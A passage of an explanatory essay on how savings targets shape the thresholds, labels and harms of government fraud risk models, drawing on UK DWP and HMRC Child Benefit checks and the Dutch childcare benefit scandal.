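# How political targets shape the objectives of government risk models

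## What is a public risk model, and where does its objective sit?

A public risk model is a learned formula or a fixed set of rules that a public body uses to choose which people to check, sanction or supervise. Tax offices use these models to choose which returns to audit, and benefit agencies use them to choose which claims to reopen. Courts in many places consult them before deciding who waits for trial in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which more than 60% of the US population lived in jurisdictions with risk assessment tools for pretrial decisions.

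When a minister promises to recover a certain sum from fraud or to reduce a caseload, an agency has to deliver it. If the agency uses a risk model, the promise can change whom it flags and how often it flags people wrongly, because much of a model's objective depends on settings that officials can change without rewriting its code.

A hypothetical agency can show where those settings are. It pays housing benefit to 10,000 households, one claim each, and knows that some claims contain an overpayment, meaning money paid beyond entitlement because of fraud, an honest mistake or the agency's own error. To find them, a caseworker has to open each file, ask for payslips and a lease, and recalculate the benefit. The agency has too few caseworkers to check every claim, so it wants a risk score for each one, a number meant to rise with the chance of an overpayment, and will check the claims with the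 highest scores first.

The agency could get the scores from machine learning, using a program that works out which combinations of rent, household size and earnings went with overpayments in past claims whose outcome the agency knows. Or it could write a rule that compares the income on each claim with the income the tax office holds and flags any gap above 500 euros. A tenant flagged by that rule faces the same caseworker, though few people would call the rule artificial intelligence. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also covers systems ranging from "deterministic rules-based systems to advanced AI", including those that only show an officer a score. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) describes how Dutch authorities have matched linked records against predefined risk indicators. *Auditing a Dutch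 Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a points formula they have used to rank students by age, type of education and distance from their parents' home.

Even a crude rule, such as listing every claim with an income gap, implies a probability. If 30 of every 100 listed claims turn out to be overpaid, each has a 0.30 chance of overpayment, and the agency can treat that figure like a score of 0.30 from a learned model.

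### Label, threshold, action, proof

The label is the recorded past outcome that a learned model predicts, such as "overpaid" or "rearrested". The choice of label can change whom the model flags. An agency may want to catch cheats, but its files record whether an earlier check ended in a correction, not whether anyone cheated. The correction is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the agency wants to find. A model trained on every correction will tend to flag households whose wages change from month to month, since their claims go wrong most easily. A model trained on proved fraud has far fewer cases to learn from and may well flag other people.

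A proxy can differ widely from the aim it stands for. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) compares what eight systems are meant to predict with what they actually predict. For child maltreatment, for instance, the predicted outcome is placement in foster care or several referrals within two years. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a US health-care algorithm that used spending as a proxy for medical need. Its scores matched costs well for both Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Liu and colleagues attribute the choice of proxy to the available data rather than to carelessness, since health-care institutions collect data mainly for billing.

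Official lists of wrongdoers have the same weakness. The American data behind *From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles* (2026) list 83 health-care providers as revoked. Of these, 27 were revoked for breaking standards or enrolment rules, and only two for billing abuse or false information. A model trained with that list as its label for fraud would mainly learn to predict revocations for other reasons.

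The threshold is the score above which the agency acts. Wherever it is set, some people are flagged although nothing was wrong (false positives), and others are not flagged although something was (false negatives). The hit rate is the share of flagged cases in which the check confirms a problem. Liu and colleagues write that a threshold usually comes from either a limit on budget or staff or a judgement about how serious each kind of error is. When capacity sets the threshold, as in the profiling of German job seekers that *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) analyses, the office selects the people with the highest scores until its places run out. An agency may also have a savings target, a sum it must recover or stop paying within a set period, and can lower the threshold until it reaches that sum.

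An agency can respond to the same risk score in very different ways. It might phone the flagged tenant, or it might stop the payments before asking any questions. A score high enough to justify a phone call may be far too low to justify a suspension. A good prediction also doesn't show whether the action will help. Liu and colleagues describe a US programme that required unemployed people to take re-employment services if a model predicted they would stay on benefits for a long time. The predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services changed the outcome.

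Finally, the harm a false positive does depends on who has the burden of proof, even if the code is identical. When the agency must show that a claim was too high before it takes money back, a false positive causes the tenant only some lost time and worry. It can leave the tenant in debt if the tenant must show that the claim was right, because some people will have lost their payslips or never opened the letter. Wang and colleagues point out that adequate means of contesting a decision reduce the efficiency that made automation attractive, so an agency short of money has a reason to limit those means.

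### When a check is worth making

The threshold is where a political target does its most visible work, and a little algebra shows how. Let *v* be the money recovered per true case, *c* the cost of a check, and *h* the harm to a wrongly flagged person: the day's wages lost, the rent that falls into arrears during a suspension. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is overpaid. Then a check has two possible results. With probability *p* it brings in *v* − *c*. With probability 1 − *p* nothing was wrong, and the check has cost *c* + *h* for no return. It is worth making if the average comes out above zero:

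*p*(*v* − *c*) − (1 − *p*)(*c* + *h*) > 0

Multiplying out, the two terms in *pc* cancel, which leaves *p*(*v* + *h*) > *c* + *h*. So the agency should flag a claim when

*p* > (*c* + *h*) / (*v* + *h*)

This is a special case of a rule that Elkan (2001) derived in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for any decision with two outcomes. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of both errors. For the benefit agency, a false positive costs *c* + *h* and a false negative costs *v* − *c*, the net recovery it missed.

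If an overpaid claim yields 1,000 euros, a check costs 100 and the harm to a wrongly flagged tenant (*h*) is 400, the threshold is 500/1,400, or 0.36. Without *h*, the threshold falls to 100/1,000, or 0.10.

The same change appears in the error trade-off, the number of false positives an agency accepts to avoid one false negative. At the higher threshold, the agency accepts 1.8 wrongly flagged people for each overpaid claim it would otherwise miss, compared with nine at a threshold of 0.10.

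Even the higher figure is below one half, so the agency will knowingly flag some people who are probably in the right. This can be reasonable, as in Elkan's example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because the loss would be so big if it were not. He also notes that costs need not be monetary, which matters for *h*, but that they must all be measured from the same baseline, which here is the position of agency and tenant before the check.

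The weak point is *h*, because the agency pays *c* out of its own budget and books *v* as income, but *h* does not appear in its accounts. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) makes a similar observation about lending, where a bad loan hurts the lender but a wrongly refused one mostly hurts the applicant. An agency that counts only its own money in effect sets *h* to zero. It is fair to object that no official could put a euro figure on a month of fear about the rent, and that a euro lost by a poor household weighs more than a euro gained by the treasury, but neither objection justifies a value of zero.

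The action also directly affects *h*. Suppose a phone call does 20 euros' worth of harm to someone with a correct claim, and a wrongful debt notice does 2,000 euros' worth. With *v* and *c* as before, the threshold is 0.12 for the call and 0.70 for the debt notice. A defensible threshold can therefore become indefensible when the action changes, even if the model stays the same.

The cost-based threshold needs calibrated probabilities, as *To do or not to do* (2021) stresses, which means that about 15 in 100 claims with a score of 0.15 must actually be overpaid. Many models produce scores that only rank cases. An agency with only a ranking can still work down the list until it meets a target, but it can't tell whether the next check is worth making. Calibration can also fail when a model is used in a new place. Wang and colleagues give the example of a pretrial tool built on cases from 300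 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the training data, so its risk thresholds lead to too much detention.

### One model, three savings targets

In this example, the agency scores its 10,000 claims, of which 500 are overpaid by 1,000 euros each. The model is well calibrated and sorts the claims into four bands.

| Chance of overpayment | Claims | Overpaid | Not overpaid | Recovered from the band (euros) | Cost of checks in the band (euros) | Wrongly flagged, running total |
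|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 500 | 250 | 250 | 250,000 | 50,000 | 250 |
| 0.15 | 1,000 | 150 | 850 | 150,000 | 100,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.04 | 2,000 | 80 | 1,920 | 80,000 | 200,000 | 3,020 |
| about 0.003 | 6,500 | 20 | 6,480 | 20,000 | 650,000 | 9,500 |

The ministry's target affects how many people the agency wrongly flags, even when the model stays the same. If the ministry asks the agency to recover 250,000 euros, the agency checks only the 0.50 band. It wrongly flags 250 people, and its hit rate is 50%. If the target is 400,000 euros, the agency has to add the 0.15 band. The sum recovered rises by 60%, but the number of people wrongly flagged more than quadruples, to 1,100. At 480,000 euros, the agency also needs the 0.04 band, which brings the number wrongly flagged to 3,020 and lowers the hit rate to about 14%.

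Whether the 0.15 band was worth checking depends on *h*. The checks bring in 50,000 euros more than they cost, but counting 400 euros of harm for each of the 850 people with correct claims turns that gain into a loss of 290,000. Checking the 0.04 band loses money even before harm is counted, because the checks cost 200,000 euros and recover 80,000. An agency that checks it anyway acts as though 1,000 recovered euros were worth at least 2,500, or 12,100 if it counts the harm. People do sometimes value enforcement beyond the money it recovers, because it deters others or because they believe rules should be upheld. But then someone should justify that valuation, which is not visible in a target stated in money recovered.

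Accuracy, the usual measure of quality, wouldn't reveal the problem. An agency that flagged nobody would classify 95% of the claims correctly, because 95% are in order. Checking only the 0.50 band also gives 95%. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people who work on machine learning for public bodies in five countries, and found the same problem in a police department. Its model of car collisions looked 100% accurate to senior managers because so few of its 40 million records involved a crash, but its hit rate was 20%.

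A better model would help. With perfect scores, the agency could recover its 480,000 euros from 480 checks, without checking anyone else. But no model can recover more than the 500,000 euros owed. The agency could still report a higher figure if tenants bore the burden of proof. Suppose that one in five people with a correct claim fails to produce the documents in time and has to repay 1,000 euros. Checking the top two bands then brings in 620,000 euros, of which 220,000 comes from 220 people who owed nothing, and the recorded hit rate rises from 27% to 41%. Even the 0.04 band, which loses money when only real debts are counted, now brings in 464,000 euros for 200,000 spent.

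A misspecified objective is a stated goal that, when an agency pursues it well, produces results that the people who set it, or those they answer to, did not want. The 480,000 target would be misspecified if the minister who set it, or the voters the minister answers to, would have objected to 3,020 people being wrongly flagged. Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target, is the best known of several explanations for how this happens.

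### Only checked claims have labels

To update its model after a year, the agency will need fresh labels, but it has them only for claims that a caseworker opened. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty and used bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases the defendant. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a closely related problem has long been known in medicine as verification bias, since doctors establish for certain who has a disease only among patients they send for the definitive test.

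Suppose the agency checked only the 500 claims in the 0.50 band and found 250 overpayments. Another 250 overpayments remain undetected among the 9,500 claims it didn't check. If the analysts treat every unchecked claim as correct, their records will show an overpayment rate of 2.5% instead of the true 5%, and every recorded overpayment will come from the 0.50 band. A model trained on those records will rate that band as risky and the other 9,500 claims as free of risk. If the analysts exclude the unchecked claims instead, they will have no evidence about those claims at all.

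This makes testing one-sided, as D'Amour found while advising a company on small loans. Where the model was stricter than the loan officers, repayment records showed who had been right, but where it was more lenient, there had been no loan and so no record. For the benefit agency it works the other way round. It can use its files to work out what it would have missed by checking fewer of the same people, but not what it would have found by checking different ones.

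Over several rounds the distortion can grow. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* for a police force with one officer and two areas. Their model is an urn with balls of two colours, one for each area. Each day a ball is drawn at random and put back, and the officer goes to the area it represents. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added. The officer finds crime at each area's true rate, so the data contain no prejudice. Even so, if the true rates are 10% and 11%, the share of visits that go to the 11% area approaches 100% with probability 1. If the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on chance and on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start.

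Real agencies have other sources of information. Ensign and colleagues found that crime reports from residents weaken the effect but don't remove it. A benefit agency gets tip-offs, but neighbours don't report honest mistakes in a tenant's income figure, so the agency probably relies more on its own checks than the police do.

Practitioners are aware of this problem. The police modeller with the collision data also told Veale and colleagues about a model of human trafficking. After a tip-off, investigators had looked into car washes, which they had hardly examined before, and the trafficking cases they found there went into the data. The modeller said the result was "models that tell us where car washes are". At a tax agency, the auditors who worked from the model's output also supplied the fraud cases for its next version. The agency's analytics lead worried that an auditor might let a case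 grow before reporting it.

Checks and other interventions also make labels less reliable, because they change the outcomes that the labels record. A tenant whose claim a caseworker corrected last spring looks low-risk this year because of the correction. Zhang and Coston describe a more serious form of the problem in child welfare, where a model trained on the raw record can treat families who did well because they got help as if they had never needed it. The remedy they study is to train only on cases that had no intervention, or to weight the data to the same effect. This works if the records capture whatever drove the earlier decisions to intervene. The step is easy to miss. When Zhang and Coston asked language models to write such risk models without a hint about the problem, none of the six language models tested in August 2026 allowed for it in the child-welfare or health-care data.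 Five newer ones did so in 23% of child-welfare answers and 2% of health-care answers. When the request spelled out the target, the assumption and the method, the rate rose to 99% or more.

The surest way to get labels for claims that would otherwise go unchecked is to check some of them at random. The US tax authority, the IRS, has done this for years. It audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, weighted to represent all taxpayers, and fits its main risk formula on those audits alone, leaving out audits of returns it picked for their high scores. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used the random audits to test other ways of choosing returns. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted yield brought in plenty of money but gave a substantially biased estimate of how much tax goes unpaid overall. Including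 even a small share of randomly chosen returns greatly reduced the bias.

Random checks are hard to justify, though, because they burden people who have done nothing wrong and recover little money. In the invented agency, 500 random checks would find about 25 overpaid claims and recover 25,000 euros, half of what the checks cost. The same number of checks in the 0.50 band would recover 250,000 euros. A manager with a savings target who chose random checks would therefore give up 225,000 euros to get next year's labels. Henderson and colleagues note that the IRS sample had been shrinking and that there was pressure to cut it further.

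## How does a savings promise reach the people who run the checks?

The United Kingdom counts savings from benefit checks in its national budget years before making the checks. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits and state pensions to more than 23 million people. Since the Autumn Budget of 2024, it has committed to £14.6 billion of gross savings from fraud, error and debt work by the end of 2030–31. Gross savings are the money recovered or no longer paid out, before subtracting the cost of the work. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer of 22 October, lists the measures: up to 3,000 more counter-fraud staff, reviews of Universal Credit and Pension Credit claims, new legal powers, and prosecutions.

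The department has to justify such savings to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that makes the official forecasts of tax and spending. Sir Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, described the process to MPs in December 2025, in a hearing transcribed in the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025). The department estimates the effect of each measure, and once the OBR is satisfied with the estimate, it builds the saving into its forecast. *Budget 2025 Policy Costings* (2025) lists the extension of Universal Credit reviews to 2030–31 as a costed measure, alongside the decision to lift the two-child limit on benefits. Once a forecast includes the saving, the government can plan to spend the money elsewhere, and if the checks find less than expected, someone has to make up the difference.

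The government funds these checks on the same expectation, that they will reduce benefit spending. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, puts the department's dedicated funding for fraud and error at £6.7 billion over the nine years to 2028–29. The department has also had a yearly savings target since 2023–24 and has beaten it both times, most recently with savings of £2.0 billion against a target of £1.7 billion. These savings combine overpayments that staff have found with an estimate of future overpayments they have prevented. That estimate depends on an assumption about how long a claim would otherwise have stayed wrong.

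A forecast can also become a target without anyone formally making it one. In November 2025 the OBR forecast that overpayments in Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, would fall to 7.5% of spending by 2028–29. When the committee's chair asked whether this was a new target, Schofield replied, "This is what we are going for." One MP called an earlier forecast for all benefits "unambitious". According to Civil Service World's *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*, the committee later asked for more "stretching" plans but also complained that the department paid too little attention to its own staff's mistakes.

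Denmark also had a savings figure before it had a system. Consultants estimated the savings first, and the state's fraud-detection system came afterwards.

### What a 3:1 return allows

British officials also work to a rule of thumb that measures against fraud and error should return £3 for every £1 spent. Schofield told the Public Accounts Committee that a former chief operating officer of the civil service had set this expectation. Schofield's department always tries to beat it.

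The rule requires a 3:1 return on average across a whole programme, so some checks can return less. In the invented housing benefit agency, a check costs 100 euros and an overpaid claim yields 1,000, so 30% of checks must find an overpayment to meet the rule, compared with 10% to cover their cost. Checks in the agency's best band, where half the claims are overpaid, return 5:1. The agency could therefore add 666 claims from the next band, where the chance of overpayment is 15% and the expected return only 1.5:1, before the average fell to 3:1. By then it would have wrongly flagged about 820 people across both bands.

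Cheaper checks let the agency check more claims under the same rule. Suppose it halves its cost per check to 50 euros by making tenants send in proof that caseworkers used to look up. It can check both upper bands in full, plus 1,590 claims from the band where only 4% are overpaid, and still report 3:1. Each of those 1,590 checks costs 50 euros and recovers 40 on average. The number of people wrongly flagged rises to about 2,600. Under a target for gross savings, like the DWP's, even the checks that lose money count toward the target.

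### Universal Credit reviews and their models

When checks produce good returns, the department gets money for more of them. Schofield described a "virtuous circle" in which the department tries something on a small scale, shows what it returns, and gets further investment from the Treasury. Targeted Case Review, in which staff recheck Universal Credit claims already in payment, grew this way. It began with seven people in February 2022 and had about 6,000 by December 2025, almost half of them employed by an outside contractor.

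The department also raised the savings it expected from the reviews, from £2 billion by 2026–27 to £13.6 billion by March 2030. According to the National Audit Office, staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025 and saved an estimated £581 million, which was 11% more than planned by that date but only 4% of the £13.6 billion. Saving the remaining £13 billion by March 2030 would require an average of £2.6 billion a year, more than all of the department's counter-fraud work saved in 2024–25.

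Schofield told MPs he thought the reviews had initially delivered £7 for every £1. He later corrected the record in writing to say that the programme "was initially expected to deliver" that return.

In 2024–25, 20% of reviewed claims were incorrect, fewer than the 24% the department had expected. The department also finds errors in 24% of the claims it samples at random for its annual statistics, so on this measure choosing claims by risk did no better than random selection. It objects that the comparison is unfair, because the random sample counts errors as small as 10p while the reviews look for larger ones. Neil Couling, the director general responsible for fraud, told the Public Accounts Committee that the figure for reviewed claims had since risen to about 28%.

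That defence is reasonable financially. But Schofield put the previous year's volume at 900,000 cases, so at a 20% hit rate roughly 720,000 reviews would have found nothing wrong. When an MP asked why the hit rate was below forecast, Couling began by saying that savings were 11% ahead.

Learned models have contributed little to these savings so far. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, Currie and Spring (2025) used 51 freedom of information requests, only seven of which the department had fully answered, to work out which models it uses. They found at least five that score claimants for risk, four of them still in trials at the time. The one in regular use since May 2022 scores requests for advances, which are loans that new Universal Credit claimants can take out in their first month. It has saved an estimated £4.4 million, about a thousandth of what the department's counter-fraud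 work saved between April 2022 and March 2025.

The department found that the advances model was about three times as good as random selection at identifying risky requests. The model also refers too many claimants aged 45 and over, and too many non-UK nationals, to caseworkers. Couling told MPs that it picks up people of pension age because they normally can't get Universal Credit, although they can if they have a younger partner. Sarah Olney, one of the MPs, pointed out that the affected groups start well below pension age. Couling said the department was retraining the model because looking at false referrals "burns money". This reason covers the cost of a check (*c*) but not the harm to the claimant (*h*), which may be fairly small here because caseworkers typically decide within a day.

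The department's public statements about such models need careful reading. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals proved right, and how the results differed between protected groups. In its answer, published by UK Parliament, the department gave none of these figures and said that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November the department told MPs it was testing a machine-learning model to choose Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

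Both statements can be true. A review is not a fraud investigation, a test is not yet regular use, and a caseworker handles the case between the score and any accusation. But a review can lead to suspicion of fraud, as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains to claimants and advisers. A model that chooses whom to review would therefore affect who is investigated for fraud, even if it never referred a case for investigation directly.

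### From travel record to suspended payment

The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), used a much simpler risk model for its checks on Child Benefit. A detailed audit lets us follow these checks from the savings forecast to individual families. HMRC pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families. After accepting a claim for a newborn, it may have no contact with the family until the child turns 16. Parents who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but if they don't report the move, the payments can continue for years.

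The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find these parents. In 2021 HMRC began talks with the Home Office, the interior ministry, about passenger records. They settled on a rule that flagged any claimant whose records showed an absence from the country of at least 12 weeks. The Home Office warned that the data could not establish residency on their own. The data came mainly from details that passengers give before travelling, so they could include people who never boarded. At first the match also used only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry could appear to have emigrated.

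HMRC tested the rule between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 79 of them for reasons such as the claimant's death, and experienced staff then looked up the rest in the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE). They dropped another 527 cases, without contacting the families, because they found continuing work in Britain. HMRC suspended the benefit of the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

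HMRC judged 61% of these claimants ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks, and took the high rate as support for suspending payments immediately. But 1,411 people with correct claims had temporarily lost their payments. The rate also depended on making claimants prove they were eligible. HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply to its letter, and its counts of eligible and ineligible claimants add up to all 3,656 enquiries, so the ineligible count presumably includes everyone who didn't reply, whatever their reason.

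HMRC used the pilot to project gross savings of £366 million over the five years to 2029–30, assuming it would find about 75,000 incorrect claims. Some smaller checks brought the projection to £389 million for a total cost of £28 million, a return of about 14:1. HMRC had earlier estimated that it lost only £10 million to £30 million a year to claimants who had left the country. It told the auditor that this estimate was conservative and left out losses prevented in later years. But the new plan assumed savings of £128 million in the first year alone.

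HMRC won Treasury funding at the Autumn Budget of 2024 on the strength of interim results, while the pilot was still running. The money was to recruit staff for a rollout from April 2025, and the Budget documents included an estimate of £355 million in net savings. HMRC presented its evaluation in April 2025 to the board, co-chaired by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, that oversees data sharing against fraud.

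In May, before the board gave final approval, a workshop of operations, analysis and policy staff changed the procedure. They moved the payroll check from the start of an enquiry to the end. They also replaced the letter for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries). The pilot's form had 14 questions and the new one had 73. HMRC didn't tell the board about either change, because it regarded them as internal matters, and the board's remit covered data sharing, not HMRC's later use of the data. The Home Office also accidentally matched absences over the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

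The rollout started in August 2025 with a few hundred enquiries a week and reached more than 5,000 a week in October. By the end of that month, HMRC had suspended payments on 23,794 claims. *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, by The Detail, a Northern Ireland outlet that helped expose the problem, describes a woman who never boarded her flight because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and another who missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis. Some people in Northern Ireland had flown out from home but returned through Dublin and over the land border, so no passenger record showed their return.

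Staff realised in mid-October that something was wrong, as calls increased and MPs complained. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month, brought back a simpler payroll check and let people confirm their eligibility by phone. By mid-November it had automatically restored payments on 5,327 claims.

The National Audit Office attributes the loss of the early payroll check to staffing and governance, not to the savings forecast. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from tax credits, a benefit that was closing, but they weren't available in time. It hired temporary workers and decided that the payroll check required too much judgement for them. No single senior official was responsible for the scheme, and nobody formally assessed how moving the check would affect claimants. However, the savings forecast came from a pilot in which experienced staff made the payroll check first,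 and HMRC went ahead without the experienced staff or the early check.

### How many families had correct claims?

The auditor compared the two stages using all the matches HMRC investigated, including those it dropped after a payroll check. The outcomes as of April 2026 were as follows:

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
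| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the pilot, HMRC suspended about 0.6 correct claims for every incorrect one it confirmed. In the rollout it suspended 1.6, assuming everyone removed by the payroll check had a correct claim. Most of the increase comes from the order of the steps. If HMRC had run the later payroll check before suspending anyone, it would have spared 5,327 families, and eligible people who lost their payments would have made up 37% of the matches, close to the pilot's 34%. The pilot's stricter version of the check might have spared slightly fewer families, because the rollout's simplified version gave claimants more benefit of the doubt.

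The fall in confirmed ineligibility from 54% to 38% is harder to explain. HMRC's initial view was that phone confirmation made it easier for people to show they were eligible. If so, some ineligible people may have passed the checks by phone in the rollout, or some eligible people in the pilot may have lost their benefit because they couldn't produce the paperwork. In the second case, the 14:1 forecast would have counted as savings some money that HMRC should have kept paying. The accidental five-year window may also have contributed to the fall, since it brought in older absences, including some from before the child in question was born.

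Press reports gave a higher share of correct claims than the audit did. The Detail reported that by 31 December 2025, 71% of the affected families, more than 17,000, had proved to be legitimate claimants, and only 1,019, or 4.3%, had claimed incorrectly. By April 2026, the National Audit Office put the correct claims at 59% and the incorrect ones at 38%. Both sources give shares of the same 23,794 suspended claims, but at different dates. The earlier count included few incorrect claims because ineligible cases generally took longer to confirm, and HMRC had completed only 10% of them by the end of December.

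The number of legitimate claims fell from over 17,000 to 14,156. The later date of the second count doesn't explain the fall, because people HMRC had already cleared should still be included. HMRC may have reversed some early decisions or classified cases differently, but neither source explains it. The April figures are safer to use because only 3% of cases were still open.

The denominator does matter when comparing the rollout with HMRC's own expectations. An internal report to the Cabinet Office in mid-November 2025, which The Detail obtained, still predicted that about 64% of cases would prove ineligible. HMRC usually calculates that share from the enquiries it opens, which in the pilot excluded people the payroll check had already removed. Leaving the same group out of the rollout figures gives 49% ineligible, which is higher than 38% but well below both the prediction and the pilot's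 61%.

The scheme still made money. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million gross, against the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. Savings per incorrect claim were almost exactly as planned, at roughly £6,300, so the shortfall came from finding about 9,500 incorrect claims instead of 20,475. Most of the shortfall arose because HMRC had stopped opening enquiries and so checked fewer people than planned. If the 23,794 cases had matched the pilot's hit rate of 54%, they would have saved about £80 million. On this rough calculation, checking fewer people accounts for £48 million of the gap and the lower hit rate for £20 million. HMRC expects to catch up later by opening more enquiries, and left its long-term forecast broadly unchanged until a planned update for the Autumn Budget of 2026.

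HMRC had much better figures on money than on what happened to families. It measured:

- the number of claims found correct and incorrect, and the losses prevented
- the number of calls from claimants, more than 22,500 by February 2026
- appeals and complaints, but only for all Child Benefit checks together.

It had no direct measures or targets for claimants' experience, and calls were the only indicator it tracked of how well it was helping people. It couldn't calculate families' average wait for payments to resume or say how many had received the 73-question form, though it believed most had. The indicators it did have could be falsely reassuring. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole didn't rise in October, when calls about this scheme did.

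HMRC later cited the low compensation as a sign that the harm had been limited. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 claimants, or about 23 pence for each of the 14,156 families with correct claims. But only people who could show financial loss or distress received compensation, so the total is a poor measure of the harm to a family that borrowed money for a few weeks and never asked for compensation. The payments imply a value of *h* close to zero, even though the suspensions took away £27.05 a week for a first child at 2026–27 rates. In the second rollout, which began in March 2026, HMRC now asks for evidence before it suspends any payments.

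### A worse hit rate can still pay

An earlier DWP tool for housing benefit also did much worse in use than in its pilot. In June 2024 the Guardian reported figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained through freedom of information requests. In the pilot, 64% of the claims the tool flagged as high risk were wrong. In regular use the share was between 34% and 37%, so about two in three flagged claimants were receiving the right amount. The reviews still returned £2.71 for each £1 spent on them.

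That return is slightly below the 3:1 expectation but a clear gain for the Treasury. If the cost of a review and the amount recovered from a wrong claim stayed the same, the hit rate could fall to about 13% before the reviews cost more than they recovered. At that rate, about seven in eight flagged people would have done nothing wrong. The Child Benefit scheme had even more room. Its projected return was 14:1 at a hit rate of 61%, so the hit rate could have fallen to roughly 13% and the scheme would still have met the 3:1 rule.

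## What did the demand to earn money back do to Dutch childcare benefit checks?

Dutch ministries gave the tax authority money for extra benefit checks and wanted the same sum back every year. Childcare allowance was one of the benefits it checked. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) reports that the tax authority wrongly labelled an estimated 26,000 recipients of this allowance as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

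The childcare allowance pays part of a family's costs, and parents pay the rest, known as the personal contribution. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment makes the rules and holds the budget. The Benefits department of the tax authority, which belongs to the Ministry of Finance, pays the allowance in advance, settles the amount later and reclaims any excess. Until 2011, it could check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later, because its IT was poor. The law had no hardship clause for extreme cases because the government wanted the department to work like a machine. The main account of what followed is *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), by a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry committee that questioned ministers and officials under oath.

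### A promise, a scandal and a business case

The coalition that took office in October 2010 promised to recover wrongly paid benefits "regardless of the level of fraud". It also cut the tax authority's budget. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister responsible for the tax authority, recalled that the finance minister had warned his colleague at Social Affairs to expect no more than €2.5 billion for childcare allowance.

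The Fraud Act of January 2013 brought higher fines and stricter checks, and the government expected it to yield €25 million a year from childcare allowance. Several witnesses told the inquiry that the Act mattered little for this allowance and created no financial incentive to treat parents more strictly. Lodewijk Asscher, then minister of social affairs, said he had much bigger problems than €25 million, and that too few parents were using the allowance. This is plausible, since €25 million was about 1% of the budget Weekers mentioned. But the witnesses were talking about the Fraud Act, and later in 2013 officials made a separate arrangement that tied money to checks much more directly.

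In spring 2013 the media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. Weekers visited the Benefits department and told its staff that enough was enough. On 28 May Peter Veld, the head of the tax authority, set up an anti-fraud management team. The same day Maarten Camps, a senior official at Social Affairs, urged him to spend part of the €157 million budgeted for extra monitoring on checking benefits as well as income tax. The ministry suggested a business case in which benefit checks would bring in extra money.

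Under what staff called the "fraud business case", the Benefits department received €25 million a year to monitor allowances, including €16.5 million from the childcare budget. It had to earn the full sum back each year by paying out fewer incorrect benefits. The money allowed the department to take on 100 full-time staff from April 2014, and the arrangement lasted until 2019. Veld told the inquiry that he preferred to fund new tasks from extra revenue rather than by dismissing employees. That is understandable in an organisation facing cuts, but it tied the new posts to the money the checks brought in.

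Gerard Blankestijn, the department's director at the time, thought the name was a poor choice. He told the inquiry that the revenue came from regular work, such as refusing applications from people who didn't live in the Netherlands. But he also said that the ministries wanted their money back, and that he covered this in his regular progress reports.

### How a small error could cost a year's allowance

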